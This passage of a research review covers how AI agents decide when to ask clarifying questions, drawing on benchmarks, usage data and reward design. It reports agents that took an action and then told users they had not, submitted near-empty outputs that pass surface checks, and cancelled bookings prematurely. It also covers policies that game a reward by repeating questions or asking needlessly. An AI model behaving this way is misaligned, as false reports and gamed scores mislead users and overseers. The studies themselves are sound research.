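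Ambiguity seems to explain only a small share of the failures in this test. One of the five agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with them. When the simulated customer explained everything in the first message, the agent still succeeded on only 18%.

The questions could also come too late, because the small model did not consider asking until the agent had used a tool. One passenger wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600" but didn't say whether that covered the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the question reached the passenger. An agent cleaning a folder should ask after it has listed the files and can see which ones the instruction leaves unclear, but before it deletes any of those.

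### Why less uncertainty may not improve the decision

Information gain doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. Asking about last week's log would also split the four readings evenly and gain one bit, but if another server keeps a copy of every log, deleting the wrong one does almost no harm. The question about the accountant's report is equally informative, and it is the only one of the two that is likely to prevent harm.

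Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that information gain is the special case of the value of information in which asking has no penalty and the agent's goal is to be certain rather than to complete the task well. They compared both methods on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model. As they allowed longer exchanges, the agent that pursued certainty went from asking about 2 clarifying questions per conversation to 9, but its correctness score never exceeded 0.54 out of 1. The agent that estimated the value of each answer reached 0.55 with 5.6 questions. The difference in correctness is small, so the main benefit was fewer questions.

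The reduction in questions was larger in simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. An agent that estimated the value of its questions satisfied about half the preferences, almost as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates useful facts from those that only sound relevant. In its 43 planning tasks, the user knows facts that are missing from the records, and a program calculates whether each fact could change the best plan. In one task, which involves scheduling rides for two vehicles, learning that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 changes the best plan, but learning that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40 does not, although the two facts sound equally important.

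A fact can affect the outcome without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so asking about it would not help the agent choose a blend. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

The agents were poor at telling facts that mattered from similar facts that did not. Before submitting their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

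The value of one question can also depend on the answer to another. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it mattered once the agent knew the other missing facts. Similarly, whether an archive holds a copy of the accountant's report matters only if the user wants the report deleted. Methods that look only one question ahead, such as those of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, can miss the combined value of such questions.

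Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, when asking carries no penalty, an answer can't make results worse on average for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best of a fixed set of actions. Such an agent could ignore the answer and act as it would have done anyway. Yet when Deng and colleagues made an agent ask more and more questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, especially in the airline tasks. They suspect that redundant exchanges distracted the agent. This is consistent with the proof, because a language model may be unable to ignore irrelevant text in its conversation.

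### Acting without asking first

The worked example left out a cautious option, which is to keep the accountant's report and delete everything else. Suppose that keeping a report the user wanted gone lowers the result from 10 to 7. The average result is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6, however harmful a wrong deletion would be. Knowing the user's answer would add only 2.4, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the agent should keep the report and tell the user why. Asking was the best choice in the first column only because this option was missing.

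If the agent can't avoid the disputed step, it may be able to make it reversible. Moving the report to a bin instead of erasing it could reduce the loss caused by a mistake from 100 to 3, the values used in the table's two columns. But this works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the bin empties automatically and the loss is then 100, an 8% chance that nobody notices is enough to make asking worthwhile again.

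The agent can also state its assumption after acting, so that the user can correct it if it was wrong. For example, it might say, "I assumed you wanted old reports deleted even if somebody still uses them, so I deleted them all, including the 2022 one, which is in the bin." Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include such corrections in their calculation. In their longest exchanges, the agent asked 5.6 questions when the user could not correct its answer. When the user could, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same correctness. Corrections are less useful for deletions, which may break the accountant's spreadsheet before the user replies.

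An agent can also answer under each reading. In *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to write up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. In one example, a user asks a jobs database for "the required experience for the best-paid role", but the database records both minimum and preferred years. The model writes one query for the minimum, one for the preferred years and one for both, and the user chooses the result they wanted.

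On a test set of questions about stories, this method scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct answers, against 75.1 for a system that asks a clarifying question when it detects an ambiguity. Only 123 of the 1,055 questions were ambiguous, and the two systems used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't show that listing answers is better than asking. Listing answers also introduced errors when a question about a story was clear. Only about 41% of the model's answers to those questions were correct, mostly because it invented further readings.

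When a request for information is ambiguous, an agent can answer it under each reading, because the user can ignore the answers they don't need. This doesn't work when the readings call for conflicting actions, since an agent can't both delete a report and keep it. The agent could list the files each reading would delete, but it would then have to wait for the user to choose, so it would still be asking a question.

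The agent may also find evidence of the intended reading in the user's earlier actions. In *Masked IRL*, a person demonstrates how a robot arm should carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a human, and gives an incomplete instruction such as "Stay away". A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one. If the person's path bends around the laptop, the model infers that they meant "Stay away from the laptop".

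The model's suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time, and it usually made only one suggestion. This result is promising, but the test covered only six preferences, each about a single object. A path that curved away from both the laptop and the human would not have shown which one the person meant. Similarly, a user's previous clean-ups can help an agent interpret a request to clean up a folder, but a clean-up in which every old report was also unused would fit both readings.

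### What the calculation takes for granted

An agent can't assign a probability to a reading it hasn't thought of. Saparina and Lapata's results suggest how often models miss one. On ambiguous database questions, their trained model produced a correct query for at least one valid reading 92% of the time, but for every valid reading only 74% of the time. On a different set of databases, the figures were 85% and 49%. A much larger model without this training covered every reading only 18% of the time on the first set. Some of these failures were faulty queries rather than missed readings, but models seem much better at finding one sensible reading than at finding them all.

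An agent may not have thought of the reading the user intended. It can allow for this by reserving some probability for readings it has missed, and by asking questions that leave room for them. If it asks "Should I delete the 2022 report, keep it, or do something else with it?", the user can answer that the report should be archived.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so readings the agent considers 80% likely should be right about 80% of the time. Small errors matter most when the stakes are high. In the first column of the table, an agent that is 97% sure should act without asking. If the true figure is 80%, acting loses 12 points on average, while asking would have gained 6. Dong and colleagues found that models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, the higher-stakes task in their test.

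The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of the losses. It can't know that a wrong deletion carries a loss of 100 unless it realises that somebody depends on the file. Checking the access records requires nothing from the user, so the agent should usually do that before deciding whether to ask.

The calculation also assumed that the user would give a correct and useful answer. If the probability of a useful answer is only a, and the agent does nothing without one, asking in the first column is worth 10a − 4, which is positive only if a is above 40%. A confident wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer. A user who doesn't know about the accountant may reply, "Yes, delete all the old ones." The agent can reduce this risk by including what it knows in the question: "Somebody opened the 2022 report this month. Should I still delete it?"

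Real people are less forthcoming than the simulated users in most tests. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 19 participants answered a planning agent's questions and accepted or rejected its plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An agent that relies on corrections may therefore learn only that something is wrong.

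Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method with simulated users who sometimes replied, "Just go with your best guess." Its advantage over simpler methods mostly held when a fifth of replies were like this. They did not test it with users who gave wrong answers.

How much a question burdens the user may be the hardest quantity to estimate. Dong and colleagues penalize every question equally, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize only messages that exceed a word limit. Both acknowledge that their methods still need work with real users. The tenth question of the morning is probably more of a burden than the first, and a user who is tired of questions may start approving deletions without reading them. Needless questions can therefore make later answers less reliable, and a calculation for a single question omits this effect.

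How much a question disrupts someone's work also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research showing that badly timed interruptions affect how well people complete their tasks, and that people need time to recover from them. An agent can reduce the disruption by asking about the accountant's report and last week's log in one message, and doing the undisputed work while it waits for the reply.

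## Whether agents ask, and how they are trained to

An agent may fail to ask for clarification because it never considers asking. Language models often recognise an ambiguous request when told to look for ambiguity, but when given the same request as a task, they usually pick one reading and carry on.

### Noticing without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether ten models could recognise ambiguous questions and whether they would ask for clarification. Both tests used the same 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. A typical example of ambiguity is "Who played Annie?", because different actresses took the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most of the models often recognised the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, in many cases 60% to 80% of the time. But when asked to answer the questions, they nearly always did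 so. The models that asked for clarification most often, from the Claude family, included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition came from a tendency to say "ambiguous". GPT-4 tended to call questions clear, and was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. The prompt for the answering task also asked for a direct answer, which does little to encourage clarifying questions. The results also come from old models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and from questions where a wrong answer does no damage, such as one about an actress.

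Agents that do real work show a similar pattern. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) gave data-science agents 51 prediction tasks in which either of two columns could be the one to predict. One task originally told the agent to predict the "count" in bicycle-hire data. The researchers renamed that column `val_1`, added an invented column called `val_2` with the same distribution of values, and told the agent to predict "value". Agents built on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted predictions for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs.

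An agent guessing between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time, so the errors are not surprising. It is more worrying that at most 4% of final answers flagged the choice in a way that let the user overrule it, even though some agents had acknowledged the ambiguity in their working. The agents could not ask questions in this part of the test, but they could have stated their assumption at the end.

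A second set of 61 tasks left out how the predictions would be scored, which is underspecification rather than ambiguity. An agent has to guess, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. Between 5% and 18% of runs, depending on the model, produced a serious attempt at the wrong objective. In another 8% to 49%, the agent made almost no attempt, submitting something like a constant or a copied baseline. These submissions were valid files, so a user who checked only that the program had run would have seen nothing wrong.

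Su and Cardie suspect that models rarely ask for clarification because developers have trained them by rewarding responses that people rate as helpful, and a direct answer looks more helpful than a clarifying question. This is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it. They also found that models asked even less often when given Wikipedia passages about the question, perhaps because the passages made it seem answerable.

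That last result could be a problem for agents, which collect a lot of material as they work. But exploring can also reveal gaps in the instructions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write database queries from instructions with missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. Asking questions resolved 11% of these gaps when the model could see only the instructions, and 61% when it could also explore the database.

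### How much an answer helps

Agents do much better when they ask and somebody answers. When Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one short question before starting work, GPT-5.4 chose the intended column in 71% of runs instead of 27%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% instead of 26%.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in office work, coding and the use of online tools. They removed one or two pieces of information from clear instructions, then ran agents on the altered instructions to see whether the loss mattered. Of the 285 altered instructions they kept, 121 were "outcome-critical", meaning that agents always failed without the information. Another 94 were "divergent", with results that varied between attempts, and 70 were "benign", because agents reliably worked out what was missing. Sorting instructions by results is better than asking people whether a sentence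 seems unclear in that it shows when an agent doesn't need to ask a question. However, the categories depend on which agents the researchers ran, because a better agent might infer more.

On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the altered instructions when it could not ask, and on 78% when it could. Its rate on the original instructions was 100%. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 42% to 74% when it could ask. How often the models asked varied a great deal with the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts at the tool-use tasks but only 11% of attempts at the coding tasks, where being able to ask did not improve its success rate. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its coding attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

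Poor questions may explain part of the remaining loss. A common fault was packing several questions into one. Pu and colleagues also found signs that agents had asked too little in 26% of attempts that included a question, and in 48% of those that failed.

The 285 instructions test how agents handle missing details, and the researchers say they did not study requests with several valid meanings. They did, however, try replacing a detail with vague words instead of deleting it. Phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail entirely could make it easier for them to notice that something was missing. If this holds generally, agents will ask about ambiguous details less often than missing ones, and tests based on deletions will overstate how good agents are at asking.

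Trinh and colleagues set a harder test, in which every task had three to five separate gaps and the agent had to resolve all of them to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks with complete information but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On software repairs, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. Part of the drop comes from requiring the agent to resolve every gap. An agent that resolves each gap 60% of the time would resolve four independent gaps in only 13% of attempts. Real requests often have several gaps too, so users face the same compounding of failures.

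Better information can also make an agent more consistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents that operate a desktop computer three times on each task. They then separately tested clearer instructions and a simulated user who, after a failed attempt, either said only that it had failed or explained what was wrong. With the simulated user, the agent could retry up to five times. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

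| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 49.6 | 63.4 |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clarifying the instruction once helped at least as much as letting the agent retry without an explanation. It helped Kimi much less, so ambiguity was probably a smaller part of Kimi's problem. The clarifications came from the program that scored the tasks, which gave the agents something close to the marking scheme, including details an ordinary user might not have worked out. Because the agents did not have to ask for this information, the study shows that it was useful but not that they would have sought it.

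### Telling an ambiguous task from a clear one

A developer can easily make an agent ask more questions by telling it to. Stoisser and colleagues compared a permissive prompt, which encouraged questions, with a conservative one. Under the permissive prompt, agents asked about most ambiguous tasks but also about many clear ones. On the prediction tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. Under the conservative prompt, agents asked fewer needless questions but also fewer useful ones. When the scoring method was missing, GPT-5.4 never asked about it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of cases.

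The prompts mostly changed how often the agents asked, rather than how well they chose when to ask. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which under the conservative prompt asked questions on 94% of the tasks with two possible columns and on none of the clear ones. But no combination of model and prompt did well on both sets of tasks, so a developer who tuned a prompt on one kind of ambiguity could be misled about how it handles another.

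Agents respond sensibly to hints about how much time the user has. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions across 300 attempts in the first case and 124 in the second. It also asked more when the missing information was critical, with averages ranging from 0.99 questions per attempt for critical gaps with the attentive user to 0.22 for harmless gaps with the executive. This is some evidence of judgement, but the agent also completed less of the work when told the user was busy.

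*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents can tell when to act and when to refuse or ask. It used 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, where the agent should carry out one task and refuse the other or ask about it. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always asks or never asks scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On pairs where the request was ambiguous about what to do, no model scored above 53.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3%. There were fewer than 40 pairs of each kind and each model attempted them once, so small differences between models on ambiguous requests mean little.

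Models were no more cautious when a task would change something, a finding especially relevant to an agent with access to a shared folder. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the cases where acting would alter files, bookings or accounts, and in 61.8% of those that called only for information. An agent that weighed the possible loss against the inconvenience of asking would take more care when its actions would change something.

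Some agents stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had not taken it.

Greater skill at completing tasks didn't bring better judgement about when to stop. Each pair of tasks had one version the model should carry out and one where it should hold back. Within each model, success on the first had a slightly negative correlation with success on the second, averaging −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models correctly held back more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. It seems developers can improve this judgement, but it doesn't improve by itself.

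### What newer agents ask about

The most recent evidence comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from the summer of 2026 (two GPT-5.6 models, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3) in four kinds of agent software. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (the limits on what the agent may do) were either ambiguous or missing. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete version.

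Nobody replied to the agents' questions. The researchers instead estimated the benefit of a reply by replacing each run in which an agent asked with its average result on the complete version:

estimated success = (1 − c) × observed success + c × average success with complete information

Here c is 1 for a run that included a question and 0 otherwise, and the researchers averaged the result over all runs. This avoids inventing a user, but it assumes every reply would give the agent everything it needed.

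| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous (%) | Success when missing (%) | Estimated gain when ambiguous (points) | Estimated gain when missing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 24.1 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Constraints | 33.7 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Replies would have helped most when the goal was missing and least when the constraints were unclear. An agent can't get far without asking for a missing goal, but it can finish a task without knowing the constraints. When the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but violated an unstated constraint every time. It is debatable whether an agent is at fault for violating a constraint nobody mentioned, as with the assumptions about permission discussed earlier. But compliance was only 46.6% even when the instructions mentioned the constraint ambiguously, so the unfairness of the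 test doesn't fully explain the violations.

Agents seem to ask for clarification mainly when they are stuck. That is the wrong trigger for asking about the folder request, because an agent can act on every reading of it and would never get stuck. It could delete the accountant's report without asking.

How often agents asked depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. A model's reported asking rate therefore means little unless the software is also named. The study included no Claude or Gemini models, and it limited each run to five minutes, which may have left agents little time to discover what they didn't know.

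### Questions in everyday use

Figures from real work look more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

Most of these stops had little to do with ambiguous wording. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). The rest included collecting test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%), and asking for approval before acting (11%). Claude itself sorted the sessions into these categories because privacy rules prevented people from reading them.

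The data can't show whether Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic says that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan for approval, may have affected the figures. Comparing how often Claude asks with how often users interrupt doesn't show this either, because an agent could ask more often than its users interrupt if its questions are pointless or the users have stopped watching. Experienced users let Claude Code act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, twice the rate of new users, but they also interrupted it more.

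In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. The agent probably should have asked for some of this information, though users may also have been correcting plain errors. Neither count includes misreadings that the user never noticed. To measure those, researchers would have to sample sessions, including ones without any questions, list the agent's assumptions, and ask the users whether they agreed with them.

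These figures are consistent with the poor benchmark results, because researchers build benchmarks around missing details that matter, while everyday coding includes many choices that a user is happy to discuss. Claude Code also asks for approval of each action by default, so its users expect to be consulted, unlike someone who asks an agent to clean a folder and then goes to lunch.

### Rewarding the pause

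Developers can train an agent to ask for clarification by rewarding it when it does. Anthropic describes building training scenarios that put Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. Claude's constitution likewise favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent must distinguish gaps it can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer.

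Anthropic also presents the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign that this training works. But complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent without the training might also ask more questions about them. Anthropic does not compare its agent with one that lacks the training, or report how often its agent pauses unnecessarily.

Academic researchers have published a similar method in more detail. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, call their system CIGAsk. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing a user who knows what the question means. The policy could ask up to three questions before answering. Its reward has three parts:

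reward = answer score + 0.3 × information gain of each question + ambiguity bonus

The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one. The information gain measures whether the user's reply helped:

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without the reply)

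A copy of the model that stays frozen during training supplies both probabilities. In one example, the user asks for an "operating loss carryforward", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and answers correctly. If that reply raised the frozen model's probability for the correct figure from 30% to 90%, the information gain would be about 1.1 and the question would earn 0.33. The question would earn nothing if the reply left the probability unchanged.

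The ambiguity bonus depends on whether the people who prepared the data had labelled the request ambiguous:

| | Ambiguous request | Clear request |
|---|---|---|
| The policy asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The policy doesn't ask | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers trained the larger model with different parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The first row shows the model before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate example conversations.

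| Reward used in training | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests (%) | Asked about clear requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.581 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer score | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Answer score and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Answer score and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

The bonus did the most to get the model to ask questions, and the information gain made those questions more useful. Without the bonus, faulty questions were about twice as common. In some, the model asked a question and then wrote the user's answer itself. When Li and colleagues calculated the information gain with the changing policy instead of the frozen copy, the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.607. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may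 not be reliable.

The training doesn't seem to have made the model ask about everything. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not seen in training, it asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions, and its direct answers were as good as the original model's. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions in two domains, databases and software repair, and found that training it this way in one domain improved its results in the other.

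### Does rewarding good answers discourage questions?

Models seldom ask questions, possibly because developers reward only good answers. In the CIGAsk experiment, rewarding only the answer score raised the asking rate for ambiguous requests from zero to only 8.7%, even though the user always replied and a good question usually led to a better answer. The increase was probably small because a policy has to try asking before it can learn that asking raises its reward, and this one almost never asked at first.

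Training is more likely to discourage questions when each question lowers the reward. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to work out which of several things a speaker was referring to, with a small penalty for each question. In one run with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, the policy stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Other GRPO runs did not collapse this way, so a developer who trains only once might miss the problem.

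An agent trained with no user present is penalized more for asking. If it stops to ask, the run ends with the task unfinished and probably earns no reward, whereas a guess sometimes succeeds. Trinh and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary benchmarks, in which an agent that guesses correctly by luck scores as well as one that would have asked. Developers who train agents on such tasks are, intentionally or not, rewarding them for guessing without asking.

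### Can a policy game a reward for asking?

A reward for questions creates the opposite risk, which is that the policy learns to ask needlessly. The CIGAsk bonus contains a push in this direction. Suppose the policy thinks there is a probability p that a request is ambiguous. Counting only the bonus, the expected rewards are:

- asking: 0.3 × p − 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × (2p − 1)
- not asking: −0.3 × p

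Asking earns more reward whenever p, the probability that the request is unclear, is above one third. If the policy received +0.3 for staying silent on a clear request, the threshold would be one half. Li and colleagues deliberately left out that reward so that the policy would not gain merely by not asking, but this favours asking about some requests that are probably clear.

The trained model asked for clarification on 26% of the clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in the financial dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, then out of 1,000 requests the model would ask for clarification on 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of the requests it asked about would be clear.

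The threshold also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The policy gets the same bonus for asking when a wrong reading would change a number in a chat window as when it would erase the accountant's report. A developer could make the bonus larger for higher-stakes tasks, but would then need someone to label the stakes as well as the ambiguity.

Trinh and colleagues designed their measure to resist this kind of gaming. The score, Ask-F1, applies the earlier F1 formula to precision (here the share of questions that are relevant) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves). An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores just 14.5%. The formula leaves a loophole, because a repeated question still counts as relevant. An agent that resolves all four gaps in a task with four relevant questions, but also asks four irrelevant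 ones, scores 67%. If it then repeats its relevant questions until it has asked 16 of them, its score rises to 89%, although the repeats resolve no more gaps. The researchers trained on an adjusted version of the score, which may prevent this. Giving credit only for the first question about each gap would close the loophole.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* includes a method whose policy asked relevant questions that did not help. The policy identified the right object 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a model that never asked, and the questions lowered its reward from 0.584 to 0.486. Another method in the study asked in every ambiguous case and no clear one, and stopped after the right number of questions 98% of the time. Good judgement about when to ask is therefore possible in a small, well-defined task, where the policy can count the remaining candidates. It is much harder to list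 the possible readings of a request like the one about the folder.

### Users who always answer

All of this training and most of the testing used artificial users who cooperate. CIGAsk's user knew the intended meaning and could reply accurately. In *HiL-Bench*, a language model gave a prepared answer if a question addressed one of the planned gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Stoisser and colleagues describe their answerer as idealised, and say that their results don't estimate how well agents would do with real colleagues.

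Real people answer less helpfully than perfect users, as the earlier study of planning agents found. A policy trained only with perfect users has never had to handle "whatever you think best", a partial answer, or a confident wrong answer. It might treat any reply as permission to proceed, since every relevant reply in training was correct.

Li and colleagues found that their main result held when they replaced GPT-4o with a smaller open model as the simulated user, but that user was also cooperative. They leave noisy and human replies to future work. A developer could begin by making the simulated user unhelpful some of the time and rewarding the policy when it asks again more simply, checks the files itself, or leaves the disputed report alone. The developer would still need to check simulated users against real ones, because a language model told to be vague may not be vague in the way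 an accountant's colleague is.
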